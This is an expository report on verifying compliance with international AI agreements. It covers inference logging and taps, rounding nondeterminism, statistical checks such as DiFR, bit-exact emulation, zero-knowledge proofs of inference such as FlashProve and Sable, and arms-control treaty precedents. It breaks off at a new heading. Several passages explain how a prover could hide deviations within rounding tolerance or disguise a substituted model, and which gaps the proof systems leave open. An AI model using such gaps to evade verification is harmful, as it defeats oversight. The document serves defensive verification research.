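Cankaya and colleagues have designed a device that combines the tap and the warden. They would put it inside the data centre, just after the point where incoming traffic is decrypted. The two sides would jointly generate any random numbers the warden needs, so that neither side can choose them. Cankaya and colleagues expect that developing a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, plus a comparatively small amount for parts.

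Amodo, whose pilot records traffic on a rack of Nvidia chips and recomputes the work, is developing several of the components. It has compared types of network tap on signal loss, reliability and added delay. It is also testing whether simple fibre splitters still work on the fastest links, which carry 53 to 112 billion symbols per second. Chips in a training cluster exchange gradients over such links, so if the splitters don't work there, the verifier may have to put the whole cluster inside one monitored perimeter.

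Amodo has also tried wiping a rack's memory in a way that an outsider can check. The verifier fills the memory with random data and asks for random parts of it back within a time limit. If the data fills all the memory and storage, no room remains for an undeclared model. The first test took about 24 hours for a rack and appears to have left more than 100 terabytes of drive storage unwiped, which is ample space for a large model. Cankaya expects that wiping working memory alone would take tens of minutes, and that most of the hours go to the storage drives built into the servers.

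Cankaya's target is for the whole system to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. The estimate for the taps would no longer hold if the traffic crossing the monitored link were more than about 100 times the volume of requests and answers. It is still unclear what that traffic consists of. Much of it is unrelated to inference, and the operator would have to explain or restrict that part too.

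### Why two honest runs can differ

All this depends on repeating a computation and getting the same result. Two runs of the same model on the same question often give different answers, even when the prover is honest. If the verifier has to excuse such differences, a prover can pass off a real violation as one of them. Computers in the isolated room might also produce different results even when all are working properly.

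The differences come from rounding. A chip stores each number in a fixed number of bits, so it has to round the result of every addition. The order of the additions can then change the total. Badash and colleagues give an example in a 16-bit format whose largest number is 65,504:

(65,504 − 65,504) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1

65,504 + (−65,504 + 1) = 65,504 − 65,504 = 0

In the second line, the sum in brackets should be −65,503. But numbers of that size are 32 apart in this format, so the chip rounds it back to −65,504 and the 1 disappears.

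A language model does billions of additions for every token, and three things commonly change their order.

A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size changes with demand. The software splits long sums differently for different batch sizes to keep the whole chip busy.

**Software.** Each operation runs as a small program called a kernel, and a new version of a software library may choose a different kernel.

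**Chip type.** Different chip designs group and round the numbers differently. Badash and colleagues ran the same short calculation on two types of Nvidia chip. One returned 0.002 and the other 0.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, explains that users see varying answers mainly because the batch containing their request changes. People often blame the chip itself, but the company points out that repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same data always gives exactly the same result.

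Small rounding differences can change much of a model's output. Usually one token scores well above the others, so rounding doesn't affect which is chosen. When two tokens are almost tied, rounding can decide between them, and every later token depends on that choice. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, ran 350 requests through a model with 8 billion weights, first one at a time and then in changing batches. The two answers to a request usually began with hundreds of identical tokens, but they diverged quickly after the first difference. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the problem is especially pronounced in reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps.

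A verifier can prevent this divergence by giving the model the recorded answer and checking which token the model would have produced at each position, instead of having it generate a new answer. This also takes less computing time, because a model can process the tokens of an existing text in parallel but has to generate new tokens one at a time.

### Accepting small differences

One way to deal with rounding is to measure how far the recorded answer differs from the re-run and accept small differences. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes two such methods. They are meant for customers who want to know whether a company is running the model it advertises, but a treaty verifier could ask the same question.

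Their first method, Token-DiFR, needs only the answer and the random seed. A model gives every possible next token a score. The software then adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total:

total for token i = ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ

Here ℓᵢ is the model's score, gᵢ is the random number, and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how varied the answers are. Anyone who knows the seed can reproduce the random numbers, so an honest prover and verifier should almost always pick the same token. In the experiments they did so more than 98% of the time. When they differ, the verifier calculates

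gap = total for the verifier's token − total for the prover's token.

Rounding should produce only small gaps, because it changes the choice only when two tokens are nearly tied. The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with averages from runs it knows to be honest.

Activation-DiFR compares the model's internal values instead. While answering, the prover compresses the long list of numbers the model calculates for a token into a short one, using a randomly generated formula that both sides share. The verifier does the same during the re-run and measures the distance between the two short lists. This reveals differences even when both sides pick the same token, but the prover has to save extra data while the model runs.

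Karvonen and colleagues tested both methods on three models with 8 to 30 billion weights, using about a million tokens per configuration. The honest runs used different chips, different numbers of chips and different inference software. Each faulty run changed one thing, such as storing the weights in 4 bits instead of 16, which makes a model cheaper to run but slightly worse. The table shows roughly how many tokens each method needed to detect faulty runs reliably on the 8-billion-weight models, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

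| Change | Token-DiFR | Activation-DiFR |
|---|---|---|
| Weights stored in 4 bits | 300 | As few as 2 |
| Wrong random seed | 100–500 | Cannot detect it |
| Record of earlier tokens stored in 8 bits | 1,000–5,000 | About 4 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | Up to a few thousand | Cannot detect it |

Activation-DiFR does not detect a wrong seed or temperature because it checks the model's calculations, not how the software chose the tokens. It needed 25% to 75% less data than the best earlier method of the same kind.

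The results were weaker for the largest model when the honest runs came from different types of chip. Token-DiFR still caught the larger changes but no longer reliably caught the change in temperature. When the verifier used the same chips and software as the prover, a few thousand tokens were again enough. One honest software package differed so much from the others that the researchers left it out of their main comparison for this model. A treaty would need a rule for such cases, because the more kinds of equipment it accepts as honest, the larger the differences the verifier has to ignore.

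The researchers also tried a simple disguise for a cheaper model, which reduced a cruder statistical test to near chance, but Token-DiFR still detected the change. A state has far more resources than the opponent in that test, however, and any tolerance allows some deliberate deviations small enough to pass as rounding. Statistical checks can limit how much a prover hides this way, but they can't rule it out.

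### Making the order independent of the batch

Thinking Machines Lab's solution is to rewrite the kernels so that they add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. A request then gets exactly the same answer however busy the server is, as long as the chip and software stay the same. The developers of vLLM and SGLang, two widely used inference programs, have adopted this approach. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, built batch-invariant kernel libraries for its V4 models, which it described in April 2026. According to Cankaya, the libraries work for a frontier-scale model.

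Published figures for the slowdown differ widely. Cankaya (2026) writes in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* that the 2025 kernels reduce throughput, the number of tokens produced per second, by about 20%. According to a forum comment, Thinking Machines Lab reports 5%. Cankaya also writes that DeepSeek claims minimal overhead for its kernels in general and negligible overhead for generating text.

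The 20% figure in Thinking Machines Lab's post comes from its discussion of a single kernel, for matrix multiplication. In the same post, a complete job took 26 seconds with ordinary vLLM, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version, and 42 seconds after improvements to another kernel. Going from 26 to 42 seconds means a 62% longer run, or 38% less throughput. The 20% that Cankaya cites therefore understates how much the kernels slow a working system.

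Later measurements vary too. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an overhead of 34.35% for SGLang, against 61.5% for Thinking Machines Lab's version. The second figure is the increase from 26 to 42 seconds, so both appear to measure extra time. Gond and colleagues found a larger loss in SGLang, where switching to deterministic mode with 11 simultaneous requests cut throughput from 931 to about 415 tokens per second.

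| Measurement | Throughput lost |
|---|---|
| One kernel, Thinking Machines Lab | 20% |
| Complete job in vLLM, Thinking Machines Lab | 38% |
| SGLang, LMSYS | About 26% |
| SGLang with 11 requests at once, Gond and colleagues | 56% |
| DeepSeek-V4, as reported by Cankaya | "Minimal", with no figure |

The best estimate for general-purpose software is therefore a loss of a quarter to a half, depending on the workload and how well engineers have tuned the kernels. DeepSeek's much smaller loss is plausible because it wrote kernels for its own models, whereas Thinking Machines Lab says its matrix kernel was not fully optimised. The 5% figure is second-hand and concerns the company's production training, so it does not contradict the slower timings from 2025. A large developer could probably reduce the loss to a few percent, but it would have to write and maintain its own kernels.

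Gond and colleagues propose an alternative with less overhead. Their system, LLM-42, generates tokens with the ordinary fast kernels, then regularly re-checks the latest ones in batches of a fixed size. If a token differs, the system goes back to the last one that matched and continues from there. More than half of requests never need this correction. The overhead is proportional to the share of requests that need reproducible answers. Much of the saving would disappear under a treaty, because the prover would not know in advance which requests the verifier will choose, and so would need to make all of them reproducible.

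### Recording what caused the differences

In the June 2026 paper on bit-exact verification, Cankaya argues that the prover can keep its fast kernels. If the order of additions depends on the batch size, the prover can record the batch size so that the verifier can repeat the additions in the same order.

Cankaya tested this on rented Nvidia chips with unmodified versions of vLLM and another common program, Hugging Face Transformers. When the chip type, software, number format, batch size and way of splitting the model between chips were all the same, repeated runs matched in every bit. Runs on two separate chips of the same type also matched. The contents of the other requests in a batch didn't affect the results, so the verifier doesn't need to see them.

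A few kernels were exceptions because they let different parts of the chip add to a running total in whatever order they finish, and no record of the settings can reproduce that order. Cankaya found these kernels only in some models that store their weights as integers, and in one case switching to another available kernel solved the problem.

To make inference repeatable, the prover has to record five things.

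| Record | How often it changes |
|---|---|
| Type of chip | When the operator changes its hardware |
| Exact weights, in the number format used | When the operator changes the model |
| How the model is divided between chips | When the operator reorganises the cluster |
| Software versions and any custom kernels | With each update |
| Batch size | Potentially with every token |

Only the last item changes constantly, adding one whole number to the log for each pass through the model. If a server processes new prompts and generates answers in the same pass, the prover has to log a little more. The prover also needs the random seed and temperature to reproduce the choice of tokens.

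The verifier may not have the same chips as the prover, or may not trust them. Cankaya therefore wrote an emulator, a program that imitates Nvidia chips on an ordinary processor. Badash and colleagues had already done this for matrix multiplication, and Cankaya's emulator adds the other operations in a language model. One is the exponential function, which Nvidia chips only approximate, so Cankaya ran every possible 32-bit input through the chip and stored the results in a 4-gigabyte table.

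The emulator reproduced the main building blocks of a model with 4 billion weights on four types of chip. In one test it matched all of the roughly 71 million intermediate values. It also matched a complete pass through the model's 36 layers on an A100, though only for texts of up to 250 tokens.

Exact matching detects changes that a statistical comparison misses. Cankaya also re-ran work on a different generation of chip without correcting for the change of hardware. Storing the weights differently still produced a difference more than 20 times as large as the one caused by the hardware, but the effect of a different batch size could not be distinguished from the hardware's. A verifier who wants to check the batch size therefore needs the same type of chip or an accurate emulator.

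The emulator is slow, but random sampling keeps the work manageable. Cankaya considers 3,200 sampled requests of 6,000 tokens each, enough for a 96% chance of catching a prover that has falsified 0.1% of its records. For a model that uses 100 billion weights per token, re-running them takes

2 × 100 billion × 3,200 × 6,000 = 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

About three server processors could do this in a day at normal speed. Cankaya expects emulation to make it at least ten times slower, so it would take about 30 processors. The most demanding case in the paper, with ten times as many requests and 100,000 tokens in each, would take about 2,750. That is still a small number compared with the 100,000 AI chips in a large data centre.

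The emulator has so far been shown to work only for a small model on Nvidia hardware. It does not yet cover mixtures of experts, which use only some of their weights for each token and which include most leading models. Several models of this type did give identical results when Cankaya repeated runs on the same setup. On the H100, the emulator also failed to match some very short texts, for which Nvidia's software chose an undocumented kernel. Cankaya did not test training, where kernels that add numbers in an unpredictable order are more common. Deterministic replacements exist, and Cankaya says developers of leading models already prefer them.

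### Changing the software or keeping better records

Batch-invariant kernels and better records both make inference repeatable, but they put the burden in different places.

| | Batch-invariant kernels | Records of batch size |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the prover | Lower throughput, or the work of writing fast custom kernels | One extra number in the log for each pass |
| Cost to the verifier | The same chips, or an emulator for a fixed set of kernels | The same chips, or an emulator that also follows every change of kernel |
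| Whether the answer can expose a false batch size | No | Often |

The last row gives the verifier a reason to prefer ordinary kernels. If a prover secretly adds requests to a batch, ordinary kernels will often round differently, and the recorded answer will no longer match a re-run at the declared batch size. This check can miss some added requests, because some batch sizes give identical results. Batch-invariant kernels remove the evidence because they are designed to give the same answer for every batch. Cankaya suggests that an agreement could even require kernels whose results depend on whatever the parties want to check.

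Keeping records is much easier for the prover, but someone must first work out how each chip and software library does its arithmetic. Nvidia's main matrix library is proprietary, and Cankaya found no obvious pattern in how it chooses kernels, so the emulator relies on a catalogue of the library's choices. Each new chip or major software update may require more of this work. A chip maker could save the verifier most of it, without changing the chip, by publishing the order of additions and the rounding rules.

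Both approaches mainly require the operator to have stable software, complete logs and kernels that add numbers in a predictable order. They don't require a simpler model or one that people understand better. Developers already have a commercial reason to meet some of these requirements, because small numerical differences between the program that generates attempts and the one that updates the weights can make reinforcement learning unstable. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* describes training a model with 1.7 billion weights while the two programs' calculations matched bit for bit. A developer that had made its programs match in this way would already have much of what a verifier needs to re-run its inference.

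## Cryptographic proofs of inference

Re-running inference requires a room where the verifier's computers handle the prover's weights. With a zero-knowledge proof, the weights stay on the prover's machines. The prover does a lot of extra computation to produce a file that lets the verifier confirm that a particular model gave a particular answer. Until recently this was practical only for fairly small models. In November 2026 Anthropic published a system that produces such proofs for a model with 400 billion weights.

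### How the proof works

The systems differ in their mathematics, but Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, describes one in enough detail to show the main steps.

1. The prover publishes a commitment to the weights.
2. It runs the model on a prompt and keeps the intermediate values.
3. It writes the run as a very long list of equations between whole numbers, and commits to the values in them.
4. It answers random challenges that would expose any equation that doesn't hold.
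5. It puts its answers in a file, the proof, which anyone can check against the commitment, the prompt and the output.

Most of a model's work is multiplication and addition, which translate directly into equations. Rounding becomes an equation with a remainder. For example, 1,003 divided by 16 is 63 to the nearest whole number, which the prover can show by writing

1,003 + 8 = 16 × 63 + 3

and proving that the remainder, 3, lies between 0 and 15. (The 8 is half of 16, and makes the division round to the nearest number instead of down.) Functions such as the exponential don't reduce to a few multiplications. For these, the prover uses a fixed table of inputs and outputs and proves that every pair it used appears in the table.

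Checking the equations one by one would take the verifier at least as long as running the model. Instead, the two sides combine them. Subtracting the right side of each equation from the left gives an error e, which should be zero. They multiply each error by a random number r and add up the results:

r₁e₁ + r₂e₂ + … + rₙeₙ

If every equation holds, the total is zero. If any equation fails, the total is almost certainly nonzero, because the prover committed to its values before it knew the random numbers.

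The prover also does the addition, using a procedure called sumcheck. In each round, it sends a short formula that gives the totals of two halves of the list. The verifier checks that these add up to the claimed total, then picks a random number for merging the two halves into one list half as long. After 40 rounds, a list of a trillion terms has shrunk to a single value, which the verifier can check against the commitments.

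The two sides don't have to exchange messages live. The prover derives each random number from a fingerprint of everything it has written so far, so it can't simply choose convenient ones, and anyone can check the finished file later. Solberg calculates that a false statement has about a 2⁻¹⁰³ chance of passing on each attempt. If a cheat made 2⁶⁰ attempts, about a billion billion, the chance of succeeding would still be at most 2⁻⁴³, or about one in nine trillion.

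These steps make the proof reliable, but the values the verifier sees still reveal some information about the weights. A zero-knowledge system hides those values with random masks. Sable does not do this yet, and enough proofs together would reveal a secret model's weights, so Solberg recommends Sable only for open-weight models.

### What a proof establishes

A valid proof shows that the committed weights produce a given output from a given prompt. The output may still be false or harmful, since a dangerous model can run exactly as its developer declared. The proof also does not rule out other computation, so verifiers still need compute accounting to detect it. The prover can generate the proof later on different chips, so the proof does not establish where or when the original inference took place.

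The verifier also has to know which model the commitment belongs to. Solberg proposes keeping commitments and fingerprints of the fixed tables in a public registry, and warns that neither must ever come from the company running the server. Anyone can recompute the commitment to an open-weight model from the published weights. Inspectors testing a secret model could record its commitment, then ask for proofs that later answers came from the same weights.

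This would deal with one difficulty Scher and Thiergart see in testing models, which is making sure the verifier has the right one. Participants in a workshop organised by the research group FAR.AI gave this use a lot of attention. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, proving which version of a model is running appears feasible with current methods and commercially useful. Developers have their own reason to want such proof, because it could reveal that an insider or intruder had tampered with a model in use.

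Zero-knowledge proofs of this kind hide the weights but not the conversation. The verifier needs the prompt and the output, and Solberg points out that the prompt must include any instructions the operator adds before the user's text. A user checking their own request already has most of this. An inspector would have to read other people's requests to check them, which the isolated room in Cankaya's proposal avoids.

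### FlashProve

Anthropic released its system, FlashProve, on 2 November 2026. The team included researchers from EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that proofs of inference could help verify compliance with AI pacing requirements, as well as protect customers from substituted models. Anthropic trains leading models, so it would be a prover under most agreements.

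The team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight Meta model. It is a mixture of experts, so only about 17 billion of its 400 billion weights are active for any one token. The prover first spends about 39 minutes committing to the weights. It then proves requests in batches, after the model has already answered them. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, gives a time of 221 to 226 seconds for 24 requests of 1,024 tokens each, on one H100 and 24 processor cores. At the faster end, that is

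24 × 1,024 / 221 = 111 tokens per second.

FlashProve produces an 18.78-megabyte proof for each request. Checking a proof takes about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads and about 21 seconds on one, according to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026). The verifier needs neither a GPU nor the model's weights.

The speed of 111 tokens per second counts every token in the 1,024-token window, including the prompt. Solberg writes that by default each proof checks only one token, the model's top choice for the next token. A batch that takes almost four minutes therefore confirms 24 output tokens. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard than requiring each to be the model's top choice. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, which services often use to vary their answers, and it accepts a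 truncated reply as a valid shorter one. Solberg built a competing system and has an interest in pointing out these gaps, but the claims are specific and can be checked against FlashProve's public code.

Proving also takes far more compute than inference. Compared with vLLM running the same model on eight H100s, proving took about 72 times as much GPU time overall, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load the developers tested. The higher figure is probably the better guide to a busy data centre, where inference is most efficient. At that rate, an operator with 1,000 chips serving users would need 94,000 more to prove all their inference, so a treaty could realistically require proofs of only a sample.

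Even so, FlashProve is much faster than earlier work. *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that developers had proved Maverick's inference only once before, taking 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. FlashProve proves the same number in about nine seconds when it works in batches, or about a minute for a single request. Anthropic describes the work as "intermediate progress".

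A commitment can also be used only a limited number of times. Solberg puts the limit at 688,127 batches, or about 16.5 million requests at 24 per batch. A service that proved a million requests a day would need a new commitment about every 16 days. Making one is quick enough, but for a secret model the verifier would have to be sure that each new commitment covered the same weights as the last.

Anthropic's model Claude helped build FlashProve. Because people can find Claude's choices hard to audit, the team proved the protocol's main guarantees in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. They also wrote two verifiers. A slow one in Lean provably accepts only statements the security theorem covers, and a fast one in C++ gave the same result on every test proof. Someone still has to check by hand that the Lean statements, the technical report and the working code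 all describe the same system.

The software that makes the proofs has no such guarantee. A mistake in it can't make a sound verifier accept a false claim, but it could leak information about the weights, so the prover has more reason to worry about it than the verifier. This division of risk would suit two rival states, because the verifier can run its own checking program on its own computers. Unlike with attestation, it doesn't have to trust the prover's chips.

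### Other systems

FlashProve's predecessors worked with much smaller models. One of the best known, zkLLM (2024), took 803 seconds to prove 2,048 tokens on the 13-billion-weight version of Llama 2. Qu, Sun and colleagues (2025) designed *zkGPT* so that customers could detect a provider that had switched to a smaller model to save money. It proves GPT-2 inference, with 124 million weights, in about 22 seconds on a 16-core processor. Solberg notes that they don't give the number of tokens, so this time can't be converted into a speed per token.

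*NanoZK* (2026) makes a separate proof for each layer of the model, with fingerprints linking the output of one layer to the input of the next. Once the model has run, the layer proofs don't depend on one another, so many machines can work on them at the same time. Checking the proofs for a 12-layer model takes about 22 milliseconds, or 2 milliseconds if the verifier checks the layers in parallel. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) also divides the work, but combines the smaller proofs into larger ones, and applies the method to a DeepSeek model.

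*DeepProve* claims to be the first zero-knowledge system to cover all of language-model inference. It proves every layer, from the input tokens to the choice of the next token, and works on GPT-2, Gemma 3 and Llama 2. It reports that proving time grows more slowly than model size.

noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* describes Attestable, a startup with $20 million in funding that launched in August 2026 and says it has made proofs of inference practical. Its system handles up to about 16,000 tokens, and the company labels its benchmarks alpha results. For comparison, noze cites a 2025 preprint that reports 150 seconds per token for a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights on one processor core.

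Sable covers more of each answer than FlashProve, which was published in the same month. It proves every generated token, the rule for when to stop, and any random sampling, which uses a seed the operator can't choose. The table compares it with the systems for which Solberg gives timings.

| System | Model | Tokens | Proving time | What it proves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 13 billion weights | 2,048 | 803 s on an A100 | An approximate version of the model's calculation, with hidden weights |
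| zkGPT | GPT-2, 124 million weights | Not stated | 22 s on 16 processor cores | An approximate version of the model's calculation, with hidden weights |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | 24 × 1,024 | 223 s on an H100 | By default, one token per request, with hidden weights |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32.5 billion weights | 4,096 | 92.5 s on an RTX PRO 6000 | The whole reply, without hiding the weights |

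To compare the systems fairly, Solberg divides each system's time by the number of tokens and the number of active weights. FlashProve takes 0.56 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) per weight and token, Sable takes 0.48 to 0.75 on Qwen2.5, and zkLLM takes 30. Newer chips account for part of the improvement since zkLLM.

Sable's proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as the same inference in Solberg's own software, and about 90 times as long as in SGLang, which is faster. FlashProve, from a separate team, has overhead in the same range, which suggests that a factor of 70 to 95 is typical of today's best methods rather than the result of one team's choices.

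The systems also make different trade-offs on proof size. A zkLLM proof for a 7-billion-weight model is 183 kilobytes, whereas Sable's proof for 4,096 tokens is about 141 megabytes. FlashProve and Sable build their proofs from hash functions, which also produce the fingerprints in a commitment. Anthropic says this should make FlashProve's proofs secure against quantum computers, which would matter if states wanted to rely on records for decades.

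### Cheaper schemes with weaker guarantees

A verifier that can accept some risk of missing a violation can use methods that need much less computation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the prover commits to all the intermediate values but reveals only a few of them, along randomly chosen paths from the output back to the input. The verifier checks the calculations on those paths.

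The researchers compared this with zkLLM on the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2.

| | Path sampling | zkLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Time to commit or prove | 5.8 milliseconds to commit, plus a fraction of a millisecond for each value revealed | 388 seconds |
| Size of proof | 3.4 megabytes | 183 kilobytes |
| Time to check | 12 milliseconds | 2.4 seconds |

Checking one sampled path can miss a false calculation, so the scheme works best with many checks and against a covert adversary, meaning one who fears being caught. However, each proof contains the weights along its path. A state with a secret model would therefore want to limit how many paths a rival could see, which would also reduce the rival's chance of detecting a violation.

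*TOPLOC* records small fingerprints of a model's internal calculations as it generates text. Another party can later use them to check whether the operator changed the model or the prompt, with a fraction of the computation the original inference required. Much like the Activation-DiFR method that Karvonen and colleagues tested, the check is approximate and requires a copy of the weights, so states would still need a trusted room to use it with each other.

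*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) adapts existing techniques for private inference so that they also verify the result. These techniques either compute on encrypted data or split the work between several parties so that none of them sees all of it. Verification then adds little overhead, but the privacy techniques add a lot, so this mainly helps people who were going to use them anyway.

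### Which models are easier to prove

Some models cost much more to prove than others, and Solberg's measurements show where the differences come from.

A proof needs a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because ordinary inference can give different results depending on the software and batch size. The arithmetic inside a proof wraps round at a fixed prime number, as a clock does at 12. Sable uses a prime of about 2.1 billion, small enough for chips to handle quickly, but Solberg had to make sure no calculation in the model could exceed it unnoticed. zkLLM and zkGPT use far larger primes, which avoid the problem but make each operation slower.

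Converting a model to whole numbers makes it somewhat less accurate. Sable's version of Qwen2.5 has 8.3% higher perplexity than the original, compared with 0.7% for a standard 8-bit version. Higher perplexity means that a model predicts text less well. The most likely token in Sable's version differs from the original's at 13.7% of positions. The effect on practical tests is smaller. Its score fell from 83.2% to 81.8% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and from 88.6% to 88.0% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. FlashProve's whole-number version of Maverick picks a different token from the 16-bit model at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another.

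Sable stores queries and keys, the numbers a model compares to decide which earlier tokens matter, in only 8 bits, which causes over a third of its loss in perplexity. Using 12 bits would recover this part of the loss, but the results would no longer fit in Sable's tables, and a provable version would need extra steps for every comparison.

An operator would also have to serve the whole-number version to its users, since otherwise the answers they received would often differ from the ones it could prove. In Solberg's tests, this version was slower even before any proving began, taking 1.86 seconds to read 4,096 tokens and write 16, compared with about 1.06 seconds for an 8-bit model in SGLang.

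Nonlinear functions and rounding increase the computation a proof requires because each use needs table lookups. One Sable proof for 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5 involves about 108 billion lookups, or 26 million per token. Qwen3-32B has the same number of layers, but it compares tokens in more ways at once and has an extra normalisation step. It needs 29% more lookups and takes 32% longer to prove. Random sampling, which FlashProve omits, added only 304 lookups in Sable and made no measurable difference to the proving time.

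Mixtures of experts take less computation to prove because the prover can skip the experts that a token doesn't use. This is why FlashProve can handle a 400-billion-weight model on one chip. But proving time doesn't fall in proportion to the number of active weights. Solberg also tested Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about a tenth of its 30.5 billion weights for each token. Proving 4,096 tokens took 85 seconds, compared with 122 seconds for Qwen3-32B, which uses all its weights for each token. The work of comparing tokens with one another doesn't shrink when fewer experts are active, and the proof still has to cover the commitment to every weight. When one proof covered four sequences, which let them share the work on the weights, the gap widened to 182 seconds against 486.

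Long contexts take a lot of computation because the model compares each token with all the earlier ones, and this work grows with the square of the length. Sable took 253 seconds to prove four separate sequences of 4,096 tokens and 398 seconds to prove one sequence of 16,384, the same total number of tokens. At the longer length, comparing tokens makes up about half the work. A sequence of 32,000 tokens didn't fit in the 96 gigabytes of memory on Solberg's chip. FlashProve's limit of 1,024 tokens, including the prompt, is about 750 words of English, far less than an AI agent reads when it works on a large piece of software.

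## How earlier treaties changed the design of what they covered

Arms control treaties give some evidence of how far states would go in adapting AI systems for verification. In the cases below, states agreed to keep records, disclose information and admit inspectors more often than they agreed to alter equipment. They altered equipment mainly when the change was cheap or when leaving the equipment alone would have put them at a disadvantage.

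### Missile telemetry

A missile on a test flight radios measurements, called telemetry, back to the people testing it. Telemetry is also useful to a rival who can read it. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* explains that it helps to show how heavy the missile is, how much weight it can deliver (its throw-weight), and how often it manoeuvred to release a warhead. The SALT II treaty of 1979 prohibited the United States and the Soviet Union from hiding telemetry that the other side needed for verification. But it didn't specify which telemetry this was, so the country running the test decided what to encrypt.

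START I, signed in 1991, had much stricter rules on telemetry. It limited throw-weight and counted warheads partly by what each type of missile had carried in tests, so telemetry was direct evidence of compliance. The treaty banned encrypting or jamming telemetry in almost all tests. It also banned storing the data in a capsule for later recovery instead of broadcasting them. Within 50 days of a test, the testing side had to hand over tapes of the data, an explanation of their format and a profile of the missile's acceleration.

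START I changed what missiles broadcast and what records the two sides exchanged, but it hardly changed the missiles themselves. The drafters took care not to force either side to redesign a missile. According to the US government's commentary, reproduced in FAS's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Telemetric Information*, neither side had to make any specific measurement on board, or fit a transmitter to a re-entry vehicle solely to broadcast data. The American Minuteman II, which already stored its re-entry data in a capsule throughout the flight, received an exemption because a redesign would have been "difficult and expensive". Both governments also said they would voluntarily stop encrypting and jamming 120 days after signing, which suggests that most missiles needed little physical change.

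The side that received the tapes could buy the equipment to play them, but had no right to get it free. New START, the successor treaty signed in 2010, divided the costs in more detail. According to the annex published by the US Department of Defense, the receiving side paid for the equipment, its delivery and installation, while the other side paid most of the cost of demonstrating it.

New START required far less openness. Russia objected to broad sharing because it would have revealed more than the United States, which only occasionally tested old missiles while Russia was developing new ones. The two sides agreed to exchange data from an equal number of launches, up to five a year. A country could not encrypt data from a launch it intended to share, but could hide data from any other. Commentary in The Daily Signal complained that the two governments had then agreed to exchange data on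 only one launch a year, and that Russia would probably choose an ageing missile.

The rule was weaker partly because New START didn't cap throw-weight or use flight tests to decide how many warheads to count. US Defense Secretary Robert Gates said the United States did not need telemetry to verify the treaty. The general ban on encrypting telemetry ended when START I expired in December 2009, although each side kept the data it had already collected.

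### Bombers and silos that look different

SALT II limited bombers that carried long-range cruise missiles, but a satellite may be unable to tell such a bomber from an ordinary one of the same type. The treaty therefore counted every aircraft of a type as a carrier once one of them had carried these missiles, unless the other side could see a difference.

The *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (FAS, 1979) distinguishes two kinds of difference between aircraft. An "externally observable" difference is any visible feature that sets one group of aircraft apart. A "functionally related" difference shows whether the aircraft can perform a given mission, as a permanently sealed bomb bay would. For cruise missiles, existing bomber types needed only an externally observable difference, while new types needed a functionally related one.

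The US Air Force marked its cruise-missile B-52Gs with strakelets, small fairings where the front of the wing meets the fuselage. GAO's *Opportunities to Reduce the Cost of Some B-52 Modifications* (1982), a report by Congress's auditors, explains that the strakelets also held larger air inlets to cool the aircraft's systems. The Air Force then planned to fit them to 96 B-52Hs for $35 million. The auditors objected that the B-52H didn't need the cooling and already looked different because of its larger engines, a difference the Soviet Union had acknowledged. They suggested that a special marking might be enough. According to AirVectors, an aviation history site, the B-52Hs never got strakelets and instead got a pair of antennas whose only function was to identify them.

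The Soviet Union made a more demanding promise, which was to alter 31 tankers of a type that the treaty classed as a heavy bomber so that they visibly could not perform a bomber's mission. The deadline was six months after the treaty entered into force, but it never did because neither country ratified it. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that both nevertheless honoured its terms until 1986.

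A similar rule applied to missile launchers. If a launcher had ever held or fired a missile with several independently aimed warheads, all launchers of that type counted towards the limit on such missiles. The treaty also counted every launcher for intercontinental missiles in two Soviet areas, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, towards this limit. Launchers built or converted later had to have visible features showing which kind of missile they were for, but the treaty exempted programmes already under way.

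Each country paid to modify its own equipment. Only the owner could make two kinds of bomber look different, and the counting rule gave it a reason to do so. If it left them looking the same, aircraft that carried no cruise missiles would count against its quota.

START I added inspections at close range. Each side exhibited its bombers so that the other could confirm which ones were equipped for nuclear cruise missiles. A side could remove a weapon from the count by converting it according to a procedure in the treaty, and the other side could then inspect the result. START I also required serial numbers on mobile missiles, and New START extended them to all the missiles and heavy bombers it limited. Inspectors who can read serial numbers depend less on features visible to satellites.

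The strakelets probably outlasted the agreement that prompted them, because the last B-52G stayed in service until 1994 and the Air Force had little reason to remove a part that also provided cooling. A physical change can remain after an agreement ends because no one bothers to undo it, whereas the ban on encrypting telemetry lasted only as long as the treaty obligation.

### Nuclear plants planned for inspection

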